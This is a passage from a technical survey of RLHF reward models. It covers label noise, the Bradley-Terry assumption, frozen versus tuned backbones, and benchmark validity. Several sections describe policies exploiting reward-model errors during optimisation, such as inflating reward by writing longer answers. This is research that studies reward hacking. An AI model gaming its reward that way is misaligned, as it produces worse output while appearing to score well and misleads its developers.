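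Agreement depends on the responses as well as the labellers. Sun and colleagues consider a case where the quality of responses to a prompt is normally distributed and labellers make more mistakes on close pairs. Doubling either the labellers' discernment or the spread of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 77.8%. This suggests that labelling gets harder as a policy improves and its answers become more alike. Meta saw such a trend, with the share of "negligibly better / unsure" labels growing over successive batches. Its helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs with a significantly better answer, but only 54.7% of the "unsure" pairs.

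Random mistakes shrink the fitted differences without reversing them. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, a 60% majority among careful labellers becomes 58%, and the fitted difference falls from 0.41 to 0.32. A 99% majority becomes 89%, and the difference falls from 4.6 to 2.1, so strong preferences shrink by a larger proportion. Noisier labels therefore also change the effect of a given β. Systematic mistakes are worse, because more data doesn't average them out. If labellers tend to favour longer answers regardless of content, the model learns to score longer answers higher.

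Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three labels per pair raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. They still usually collected one label per pair so that they could cover more pairs with the same effort. Discarding labels, even low-confidence ones, generally made their reward models less accurate.

Wang and colleagues found the opposite. They had three to five annotators for most pairs, kept the three most similar judgements, and dropped pairs where even these differed widely or averaged out to no preference. Keeping the pairs with wide disagreement lowered the benchmark score from 93.7 to 92.7, and also using all the judgements lowered it to 92.3. The two results are compatible, since several judgements of one pair are a far better sign of a disputed label than one person's stated confidence. Chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.49 to 0.88 after filtering,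 but partly because the procedure keeps the judgements that agree.

Dataset sizes reflect these choices. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 comparisons in 2020. By 2023 Meta had collected 1,418,091 and added about 1.5 million from public sources, and its reward models were still improving with more data. Wang and colleagues' filtered dataset from 2024 has 7,118 pairs, and the CRISP model of 2026 used at most 28,168. Small datasets can work because pretrained backbones are better and the labels are cleaner. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests on difficult chat comparisons, in which 70-billion-parameter models trained on larger but noisier public datasets scored below 60%. The same kind of model scored above 80% when trained on HelpSteer2, which has about 10,000 prompts.

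### Does the Bradley-Terry assumption hold?

Sun and colleagues explain that the model assumes every response has a fixed true value, to which each labeller adds a personal bias before picking the response with the higher total. If the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution, the share of labellers who prefer one response is exactly σ(r_w − r_l). If it follows a normal distribution, the result is the older Thurstone model, which replaces σ with the normal cumulative distribution function. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a more general probabilistic model. The choice of curve is mostly a matter of convenience, but the assumption that one number per response is enough is more controversial.

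A reward model computes each response's score from features of its text, so comparisons of other responses also provide evidence about that score, much as an analyst might predict a new team's results from its players. This matters because a typical response in a preference dataset appears in only one comparison. Estimating a separate strength for each of N responses would require on the order of N log N comparisons, and a preference dataset has about N/2. By contrast, in a public arena where visitors vote between chatbots, 130 models took part in over 1.7 million comparisons, an average of more than 26,000 each. Sun and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, a network reading fixed text embeddings recovers true differences in reward as the data grow. Their error bound widens where one response almost always wins. This is unavoidable, since raising the win probability from 99%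 to 99.5% moves the difference in reward from 4.6 to 5.3, and few datasets could distinguish those percentages.

#### Cycles

A single scale can't represent preferences that form a cycle. Suppose one labeller ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No scores reproduce these majorities, because the differences A − B, B − C and C − A sum to zero and so can't all be positive. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. The model can also fail without a cycle. If A beats B 69% of the time and B beats C 69% of the time, the score differences add up to 1.6, so the model predicts that A beats C 83% of the time, whether or not people choose that way.

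In the symmetrical example, equal scores reasonably summarise an evenly divided group. When cycles are less symmetrical, the fitted scores depend on which pairs the developers happened to collect. It is hard to know how often this matters, because asking each labeller for a full ranking rules out cycles within that person's answers, and a dataset with one label per comparison can rarely reveal cycles across people.

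Some methods do not use the Bradley-Terry assumption that preference probabilities come from scores. Liu and colleagues describe one such framework, by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, which works with the probability that one policy's response is preferred to another's. The standard objective is a special case of this framework when Bradley-Terry holds.

#### Different tastes

The basic model also assumes that all labellers share one set of values and differ only by chance. Suppose that 40% of labellers prefer answer A by 5 points and the other 60% prefer answer B by 2 points. A wins about 47% of the pooled comparisons, so the fitted scores put B slightly ahead. But if the two groups' scales are comparable, the average preference, weighted by group size, favours A by 0.8 points. The pooled score behaves more like a vote than an average of how strongly people feel, and a policy optimised against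 it will tend to give everyone the majority's answer.

Liu and colleagues review several extensions. A simple one multiplies the score difference by a reliability factor for each labeller, which accounts for carelessness but not for differing preferences. Personalised reward models let the score depend on information about the labeller. These need more data per person, and neither they nor a better-fitting curve settles whose preferences a shared policy should follow. The survey treats this as a choice of target, for example between an average, a subgroup's preferences and an aggregate that is robust to disagreement.

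#### Is the order enough?

Sun and colleagues argue that fitting a Bradley-Terry model does more than is necessary. Best-of-n needs only scores that put the responses in the right order, and any increasing transformation of those scores picks the same response. They therefore propose a simpler method, which labels every preferred response a winner and every rejected one a loser, then trains an ordinary classifier on single responses. The score is the classifier's output before it is converted to a probability.

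They compared the methods in more than 12,000 runs, using six language models and two datasets of helpfulness and harmlessness prompts. They used existing reward models in place of human labellers and added random errors. Judged by the response each method picked as the best of 500, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry, and they lost less as the error rate rose. Bradley-Terry did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but human labels are usually noisier than that. The simulated errors followed the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry assumes, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how they learn from limited, noisy data. The experiment doesn't show how either method handles cyclic preferences or labellers with different tastes.

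The argument from order is weaker for reinforcement learning. In the formula for the ideal policy, a score difference of 0.8 with β = 0.1 multiplies the odds between two responses by e⁸, or about 3,000. Doubling all the scores keeps their order but raises that factor to nearly 9 million. Adjusting β can't undo transformations that stretch some gaps more than others.

The same study found that comparing responses to different prompts improved the reward models, especially when the responses to each prompt were similar. In principle, such comparisons would also determine the missing constants between prompts. But the study's labels came from other reward models, whose scores may themselves be arbitrary across prompts for the reasons above. Human labellers might also struggle with such comparisons, such as whether advice about a wine stain is better than a summary of a novel.

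#### Comparisons against ratings

Another option is to train the network to predict ratings that people give each response. Earlier tests used different data for the two approaches, so Wang and colleagues collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and responses. Annotators rated each response on a five-point scale, then chose which they preferred and marked the preference as one of three strengths. The researchers trained reward models on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 comparisons. Some of the Bradley-Terry models started from that language model, and others from the model already trained to predict ratings.

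| Training loss | Started from the language model | Started from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | – |
| Bradley-Terry, ordinary | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Bradley-Terry with margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry multiplied by strength | 92.7 | 93.7 |

Regression and the best Bradley-Terry variant scored almost the same, and the researchers conclude that the choice between them matters less than using all the information in the labels. On a test of this size, chance alone can change a score by about half a point. The researchers also used RewardBench to choose which saved version of each model to report, so the smaller differences in the table mean little.

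Combining the two methods raised the score to 93.7 when the model was trained on the real comparisons. Training on pairs converted from the ratings gave 92.9, no improvement on the regression model. The real comparisons contained distinctions that the ratings had missed, since annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases where two responses had the same helpfulness rating.

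## What changes when the base weights are frozen?

Researchers use the word "frozen" in two senses. In most RLHF systems, the finished reward model is frozen while the policy trains, meaning that none of its parameters change. Developers can also freeze only the base weights, or backbone, at an earlier stage, when they fit the reward model to preference triples and train just the scalar head.

Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026), in *OR ELSE*, trained a head on a frozen backbone, then held the whole reward model fixed while they compared ways of training a policy. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) freezes the backbone but keeps updating the head during reinforcement learning, so the same response can score differently from one step to the next.

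### Fitting a linear head becomes logistic regression

With a frozen backbone, the hidden states of the two responses in a triple are constants. Let δ = h_w − h_l be the difference between them. The head's bias cancels, so the difference in scores is w · δ, and the loss over n triples is

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−w·δᵢ))

This is logistic regression on δ with no intercept. Its matrix of second derivatives is

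(1/n) Σᵢ σ(w·δᵢ) (1 − σ(w·δᵢ)) δᵢδᵢᵀ

No term in this sum contributes negative curvature in any direction, so the loss is convex and every local minimum is global. The random starting weights and the order of the data affect how fast training converges, but not the lowest loss it can reach. The loss is no longer convex if the backbone is trained too, because the hidden states then change with the parameters. The same is true if the head has multiple layers, even when the features are frozen.

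Freezing the base weights also reduces the compute needed for training. The backbone processes each response once, and the software stores the hidden states. For 400,000 pairs and a hidden size of 2,048, these take up about 3.3 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Developers can then try many settings for fitting the head without running the language model again.

The loss may have no minimum at any finite w. If some w gives every preferred response the higher score, doubling w lowers the loss on every pair, and so does each further doubling. Statisticians call such data separable, and small preference datasets usually are. With 2,048 weights and at most 2,048 pairs, some w fits every label as long as the vectors δ are linearly independent, even if the labels are random. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover implies that with 4,096 pairs, randomly labelled data are still separable about half the time.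 A perfect fit to a few thousand pairs is therefore no evidence that the head has learned what people prefer.

Developers can stop training early, before w grows long, or add a penalty such as (λ/2)‖w‖². The penalised loss has exactly one minimum, where

λw = (1/n) Σᵢ (1 − σ(w·δᵢ)) δᵢ

The weights are thus a sum of the difference vectors, in which the pairs that the head still gets wrong count the most. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of this equation for a linear head on a frozen vision-language model, and concludes that the choice of training pairs sets the direction of the reward. Optimiser settings mattered little in the paper's experiments. Across 540 combinations of learning rate, weight decay and a scaling constant, every head correctly ordered at least 99.5% of pairs similar to its training pairs, and choosing the best combination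 changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 percentage points.

The penalty or stopping point also determines the length of w, and so the spread of the scores. Developers have to account for this spread when they set the KL coefficient β.

### Fixed and adapted features on the same data

In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained reward models built on Gemma-2B-it, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, with and without a frozen backbone. They used training pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large public collection of comparisons. They then tested pairwise accuracy on held-out pairs from that collection and on two sets less similar to the training data: HHH-Alignment, which covers helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and MT-Bench, which contains human judgements of chatbot answers.

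| Training pairs | Backbone | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| 8,000 | Tuned | 66.1 | 65.1 | 67.7 |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9 | 68.6 | 68.2 |
| 40,000 | Tuned | 68.8 | 70.3 | 69.1 |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8 | 66.4 | 69.5 |
| 400,000 | Tuned | 72.1 | 73.4 | 71.2 |

The tuned models in the table used LoRA, so strictly their base weights also stayed fixed, but the low-rank additions changed their hidden states. The frozen model did worse even though its nonlinear head was more flexible than the tuned model's linear head.

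Fifty times as much training data improved the frozen model by only 1.6 points on Unified-Feedback, while the tuned model gained 6 points. This suggests that the frozen model was limited by what the head could extract from the features. The gap between the two models is smaller on unfamiliar data. With 400,000 training pairs, it is 8.3 points on Unified-Feedback, but 7.0 on HHH-Alignment and 1.7 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, the gaps are 4.9, 1.7 and 0.9 points. Part of what the tuned model learns therefore seems specific to its training data.

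Li and colleagues compared a frozen backbone with full tuning, using 15,000 pairs of answers about images from RLAIF-V, a dataset whose preferences come from AI feedback. The backbone was the two-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. On held-out pairs from the same dataset, a linear head on frozen features reached 55.1% accuracy, while full tuning reached 63.7%. Full tuning also raised accuracy on Multimodal RewardBench, a benchmark of preferences between answers about images, from 57.7% to 68.6%. These results come from single runs, but the difference is large and agrees with Yang's result.

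A head can score poorly even when the frozen backbone has the relevant knowledge. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović (2024), in *Would I Lie To You?*, trained nonlinear heads on four frozen Qwen1.5 models to score correct answers above incorrect ones. They compared the heads with picking the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the same model. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the heads did better for all four models. On RACE, a reading comprehension test, they did worse. The 1.8-billion-parameter base model scored 68.1% on RACE by log-probability and 46.6% with the head.

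The researchers attribute the RACE result to hidden states that aren't rich enough for long passages. But the same network produced the better answers, using its word-predicting layer at every position, whereas the head reads only the state at the end of the answer. The information was available during the computation, but the head couldn't easily read it from the final state. Li and colleagues found a similar gap on a second multimodal benchmark, where their largest backbone scored 64.6% when it judged answers in words and 59.9% through the linear head.

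The researchers had not tuned these backbones on preferences, but most had been through their developers' post-training, which can include preference data. In the Qwen1.5 experiments, heads on the post-trained chat versions beat heads on the base versions in every test, by 1.2 to 6.8 points. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović suggest that training on the chat format taught the models to gather information at the token that ends a message.

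### How tuning can damage the features

Training the backbone together with a randomly initialised head can distort the pretrained features and reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data, as Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022, in theory and in experiments on image classification.

This can happen in a reward model because gradient descent pushes each preferred response's hidden state in the direction w and the rejected one's in the opposite direction, with a strength of 1 − σ(w·δ). Since w starts out random, the backbone can lower the loss by making an arbitrary direction stand for "preferred", displacing whatever that direction represented before. The change is fitted to text like the training data, so on other kinds of text the features may no longer match those the head was trained on.

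As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the head alone first and then unfreezing the backbone. By then w points in a useful direction, so the backbone updates build on features that already predict preferences. The updates may not be much smaller, however. If a head predicts 64% of labels correctly and its probabilities are well calibrated, the average push is between 0.36 and 0.46, compared with 0.5 for a random head. Any benefit in reward modelling would therefore have to come mainly from the better direction of w. None of the reward-model studies cited here tests this remedy.

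Yang and colleagues see their results with 8,000 pairs as evidence of distortion, because the frozen model beat the tuned one on HHH-Alignment by 3.7 points. This evidence is thin, since HHH-Alignment has only a little over 200 comparisons, so the difference amounts to about eight of them, and the two models were level on MT-Bench. Ordinary overfitting to a small dataset could also explain the difference. Their own method provides stronger support. It adds a text-generation loss to preserve the features, and it scored 71.9% on HHH-Alignment with the same 8,000 pairs.

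LoRA lies between freezing and full tuning. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices, and trains only B and A. A 2,048 by 2,048 matrix has about 4.2 million entries. With rank 32, which Yang and colleagues used, B and A together have 131,072, about 3% as many. B normally starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained features.

LoRA's rank limits the number of directions in which each matrix can change, but not the size of the change, so LoRA can still distort features. It also loses the practical advantages of a frozen backbone, since the loss is no longer convex and the hidden states change at every step, so they cannot be stored for reuse. LoRA mainly saves memory, because the optimiser tracks far fewer parameters. Yang and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to train a two-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 pairs for two epochs,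 and about 94 for a seven-billion-parameter one.

None of these studies compares LoRA with full tuning on the same preference data, so it is unclear how much less accurate LoRA is. Yang and colleagues trained for two epochs with LoRA but only one when they tuned every parameter of a larger model, because full tuning was more prone to overfitting.

### Choosing a few features

In *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) study how to fit a linear head with few labels. They start from the idea that people may judge by a few properties even when the hidden state has thousands of entries. They add a penalty λ‖w‖₁, which is a constant times the sum of the absolute values of the weights. This penalty keeps the problem convex and, unlike a squared penalty, sets many weights to exactly zero.

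Their theory concerns how fast the error in the fitted score differences shrinks. The error of the best possible method is proportional to d/n if all d weights matter, and to k log(d/k)/n if only k of them do. Ignoring constants, the second is about a seventh of the first when d = 2,048 and k = 100. The penalised method nearly achieves the second rate if the features aren't too strongly correlated.

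The researchers froze Llama-3.2-1B without tuning it on preferences, then trained heads on two public datasets with a penalty on the head's weights (λ = 0.5/√n). The penalty improved test accuracy by at least 3%, averaged over five runs. On one dataset, about 92 of the head's 2,048 weights were nonzero with 800 pairs, and about 154 with 3,200 pairs. When the whole network was trained, the same kind of penalty on the head improved accuracy by only 0.9%.

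Both sample sizes are small enough for the data to be separable, so the unpenalised head used for comparison had no finite solution. A squared penalty might also have helped, so the comparison with no penalty can't show how much of the gain came from sparsity. The number of nonzero weights also rose with the amount of data, partly because λ shrank. The experiment supports penalising a head on frozen features, but it doesn't establish that preferences depend on a small, fixed set of those features.

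### Depth and training pairs in a vision-language model

Li and colleagues' October 2026 reward model scores text about images using a linear head on the Instruct versions of Qwen3-VL. The researchers trained the head without human preference labels and did not tune the backbones on preferences. The head on the smallest backbone has 2,048 parameters.

Each training pair consists of an image caption from the web and a damaged copy of it. Most copies change a colour, number or spatial word, such as turning a red fence blue. Others shuffle the sentences, attach the end of another caption, or substitute the caption of a different image. One processor core can produce 22,000 pairs in ten seconds. Editing one fact preserves the author, the style and often the length, so the head can't use these to tell the two captions apart. Each training step compares every original in a group of eight with every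 damaged caption in the group.

The head reads an intermediate layer and averages its hidden states over the response's tokens. The best layer was four below the top for the two-billion-parameter model, six below for the four-billion one, and twelve below for the two largest. On the four-billion model, moving from the last layer to the best one raised accuracy on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench from 57.5% to 63.3%, but the researchers had used that benchmark to choose the layer. On VL-RewardBench, which they had not used for that choice, accuracy rose 2.1 points, from 65.9% to 68.0%. A model from another family, GLM-4.1V-9B, gained only 0.4 points on VL-RewardBench.

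The largest head scored 72.4% on VL-RewardBench, compared with 65.8% for GPT-4o, and the researchers estimated the training cost at about a thousandth of that of full fine-tuning. Frozen heads did poorly on RLAIF-V because its pairs are of a different kind. On held-out pairs of the same kind as their training data, frozen two-billion-parameter heads reached 82% to 92% with damaged captions and 55.1% with RLAIF-V. The backbone's features already encode whether a caption matches an image in a form that a linear head can read, but without changing those features it is harder to predict which of several plausible answers raters prefer.

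The pairs also determine which reward the head learns. Li and colleagues sorted the damaged captions by how clearly CLIP, an older model that matches images with text, detected the damage. They trained one head on the quarter where CLIP detected it most clearly and another on the quarter where CLIP detected it least clearly. The two heads had similar overall scores on the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, 59.7% and 60.3%, but their strengths differed on VL-RewardBench. One scored 78.4% at spotting hallucinations and 56.8% on reasoning, while the other scored 72.0% on hallucinations and 63.4% on reasoning.

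Unwanted features can enter in the same way. In the benchmark's category for safety and bias, correctness is correlated with answer length. Heads trained on the same pairs scored 99.8% in this category with the two-billion-parameter backbone but 18.7% with the eight-billion one. Reward fell with response length in the smaller model and rose with it in the larger. Training can't remove such a feature from a frozen backbone. It can only reduce the weight the head gives it, and these pairs provided little signal for doing so.

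In another experiment, the researchers let a policy write several answers to each prompt, used automatic checks to separate correct from incorrect ones, and retrained the head on 3,462 of the resulting pairs. Letting this head choose among 16 captions lowered the rate of captions mentioning absent objects by 5.1 points, compared with taking the policy's single most likely caption. Heads trained on damaged captions had not produced this improvement. But the retrained head's accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% and 68.2% for the earlier heads. The measured gain is narrow because the same check for absent objects labelled the captions and graded the result.

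### Features tuned on preferences before freezing

Some reward models freeze the backbone only after training it on preferences. Their results show how well a new head can perform on features already trained for reward modelling, so they are not evidence that raw pretrained features are sufficient.

ArmoRM, from 2024, is an early example. Its developers took a backbone already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model, froze it, and fitted linear outputs for 19 attributes on its features, using labels from several datasets. A separate small network uses the prompt to set each attribute's weight in the final score, so the weights can differ between a request for code and a request for a story.

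In November 2026, Wang, Wu and colleagues described a similar design in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They first used LoRA to train Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters as ordinary scalar reward models on 95,017 preference pairs. They then froze both the base weights and the LoRA additions. At each of six layers, they took the hidden state at the end of the response and the average hidden state over its tokens, which gave 30,720 features per response for the smaller model.

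Five linear heads take these features as input and score accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. Two large language models graded 18,800 responses from 1 to 5 on each dimension, and each head learned to predict the average of the two grades rather than a preference between responses. The final reward is the mean of the five outputs. There are more features than graded responses, so the researchers ended training once the error on separate validation data stopped falling.

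The five scores are only partly separate. When the researchers made 200 responses less clear, the clarity score fell by 0.93 on average, but the compliance score also fell by 0.86. In each of their five such tests, though, the targeted score fell the most.

Averaged over four benchmarks, the variants scored as follows:

| Reward model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA scalar model alone | 61.25 | 62.46 |
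| Five heads, backbone not adapted | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Five heads, adapted backbone, last layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |
| Five heads, adapted backbone, six layers | 66.02 | 68.06 |

Adapting the backbone before freezing it added 1.3 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger. But heads on the unadapted backbone already beat the LoRA model by about 3.5 points, although it had trained on ten times as many pairs. Reading six layers instead of one explains little of this, since the last layer alone did nearly as well. Most of the improvement over the scalar model therefore probably comes from the two teacher models' detailed grades, so the result is better evidence of the value of those labels than of the effect of freezing.

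The table also suggests that preference tuning changes where the useful information is. Choosing the right layer made a large difference in Li's four-billion-parameter model but little in the adapted Qwen3 models. The best position within the response also differed. In one of Li's full training runs, reading only the last token was 7.5 points worse than averaging over all tokens. In the adapted Qwen3 models, the end of the response was the better place to read, by 1.4 and 1.8 points. Tuning with a scalar head may gather information where that head reads it, although the two studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

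If the features are already good, replacing the head may not help much. Hadji-Kyriacou and Arandjelović tuned a 551-million-parameter model together with a reward head, then froze the backbone and trained new heads for three groups of tasks. No score changed by more than about 0.3 points. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* argues for updating a head on tuned features because repeatedly retraining the whole reward model alongside the policy would take too much computation. It also cites evidence from other areas of machine learning that retraining only the last layer on a small dataset can make a network more robust.

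### Evidence on over-optimisation

None of the studies cited here directly measures whether reward models with frozen backbones are more or less prone to over-optimisation than tuned ones, and there are plausible arguments both ways. Freezing could reduce over-optimisation because it keeps general features that tuning might distort, and because a small head can memorise fewer individual labels. But reward models with frozen backbones are usually less accurate on ordinary preference data, which leaves more errors for a policy to exploit, and more labels do little to correct those errors if the features limit accuracy.

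Yang and colleagues ran over-optimisation experiments with both best-of-n and PPO, but they discuss results only for reward models with adapted backbones. Li and colleagues tested heads on frozen backbones by using them to choose among up to 16 responses, which is milder optimisation than reinforcement learning.

Rane and colleagues trained policies against a reward model with a frozen backbone, a compressed Llama-3.2-1B, and a head of about a million parameters. The whole experiment ran on one consumer graphics card. After three passes through 8,000 pairs, the reward model ordered only 60% to 61% of them correctly, even though it had trained on those pairs. The study reports this reward model's scores for the policies' responses, with no human ratings or independent reward model to check them. A higher score could therefore mean that a policy improved or that it got better at exploiting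 the reward model's errors.

To test this directly, researchers could fit reward models with frozen and tuned base weights to the same triples, labelled by a separate model that stands in for human judgement. They could then optimise identical policies against each reward model and use the separate model to track true quality as the KL divergence grows.

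## Does accuracy on held-out pairs show that a reward model is fit to be optimised?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its pairwise accuracy. They set aside some preference triples before training, score both responses in each, and count how often the preferred response scores higher. Random guessing gives 50%. The test takes little compute because it requires no policy training.

Disagreement between labellers sets a ceiling on held-out accuracy. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters only on summaries of Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles. It agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, and labellers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The ceiling here is between about 67% and 79%, calculated in the same way as for the Reddit summaries. An accuracy of 66% may therefore be good on one dataset and poor on another.

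Average accuracy can also hide a consistent error. When labellers made small edits to improve a summary, the same reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time. But when the improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Some disagreement disappears if the model's input identifies whose preference it has to predict. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests cases where the right answer depends on the individual user. An oracle scores close to 100%, but the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scores below 76% in every domain. A larger model isn't necessarily more accurate, since a reward model with 20 billion parameters did worse in all three domains than one with 7 billion from the same family.

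### Accuracy, data and model size

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Doubling the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the model size raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, going from 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds about 3.3 points, and going from 160 million to 13 billion parameters adds about 11.

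*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), from Anthropic, fitted a formula to reward models trained on its helpfulness data:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of comparisons. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about 1 point and doubling the size about 0.5. The formula didn't carry over to Stiennon's summarisation data, where behaviour changed sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters.

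Later studies used far more pairs and found that the benefit depends on what the test measures. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from the StackExchange forums, using votes as labels. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, loss fell as a power law with more data at every model size. On questions with a verifiable answer, mainly the larger models improved. On subjective preferences, there was no clear trend. The researchers suggest that style is one reason, because the models' scores depended less on length and richness as training went on, while some subjective tests favour longer or richer answers.

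Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after checking them. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding checked pairs continued to improve it. Checking raised the average benchmark score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they also had written guidelines, a search engine and language-model assistants.

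Trained on the full dataset, reward models built on Qwen3 averaged 70.9 over seven benchmarks with 0.6 billion parameters and 79.3 with 8 billion. An 8-billion-parameter model built on Llama 3.1 averaged 85.8 with the same data. Changing the backbone therefore raised the average by 6.5 points, nearly as much as the 8.4 points gained from a thirteenfold increase in size.

These studies measure accuracy or loss, which is easier than measuring how much a policy gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) measures that gain, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for human judgement. The stand-in's score is called the gold reward, and the score of the reward model being optimised is called the proxy reward. The study trained proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. A curve based on the square root of a logarithm fitted the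 gains well across model sizes, noise levels and optimisation methods.

### How RewardBench 2 works

The original RewardBench (2024) became the standard test, and leading models soon scored above 90%. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring above 90 on RewardBench didn't consistently do better on seven newer benchmarks than those scoring about 80. Of the 20 highest-scoring models, 16 shared a base model or had very similar training data.

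*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions that people put to chatbots, and the researchers checked that none of the prompts appear in twenty common tests of language models. In five domains, the reward model scores one correct response and three incorrect ones, and gets credit only if the correct one scores highest, so guessing gives 25%. These five domains are factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic ("focus"), and following precise instructions such as answering without the letter u.

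The sixth domain, "ties", has questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model should score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups should be larger than the spread among the correct answers. Otherwise a policy trained on those scores might learn to always give the same correct answer, such as "red".

Models score about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Part of the drop comes from the format, which requires a model to place the correct response above three others instead of one. A model that ordered 90% of pairs correctly and made independent mistakes would do this only 73% of the time. The new questions are also harder, especially those on following precise instructions, where most models score below 50%. Overfitting to the old benchmark may also contribute,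 since scores on the two versions matched less closely for other developers' models than for models the researchers had trained themselves.

The following table shows some of the highest scores from 2025:

| Model | Type | Average | Precise instructions | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Scalar | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | Judge | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 |
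| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 76.5 | 41.9 | 69.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Judge | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 |

The judges are language models that pick or rate responses in words. Newer judges may well do better. Liu and colleagues report a score of 86.5 for an experimental version of the top model, which they also trained on discarded pairs with the labels reversed.

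### From benchmark scores to better policies

Malik and colleagues tested whether reward models' benchmark scores predict their usefulness. For best-of-n, they generated 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. Li and colleagues found no such link for their vision-language heads.

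The result for PPO was much weaker. The researchers trained one policy, the 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3, against 17 reward models. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine tests. Very low benchmark scores did indicate poor reward models, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced similarly good policies, which averaged around 60 on the nine tests. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy; these had started from a different language model than the policy or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own model rather than use the published reward model directly.

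Other studies found that reward models with similar test results can behave differently in reinforcement learning. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three kinds of reward model performed about equally well in best-of-n, but two led to a rapid fall in gold reward under PPO. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a higher RewardBench score didn't necessarily lead to a better policy, and that how easily the policy could exploit the reward model mattered more. Response length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model than with a 7-billion-parameter one, where the policy raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers.

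A more accurate reward model can produce a worse policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories is better, some answering directly and others reasoning in words first. The labels came from a 32-billion-parameter gold judge trained on Reddit votes. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct judges did at every size. But policies trained with the direct judges reached the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In a separate experiment, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3%.

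The gold judge also answers directly, so it may share preferences with the direct judges. When a different language model compared the best stories from two of the settings, it chose the one from the direct judges' policy in 42 of 80 cases, which is inconclusive. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning is harmful. It still shows that the most accurate judge may not be the one that raises the gold rating most.

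### Reward variance

Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the difference. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied the consequences in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores for responses sampled from a given policy on one prompt. It is low when the policy's likely responses all get nearly the same score.

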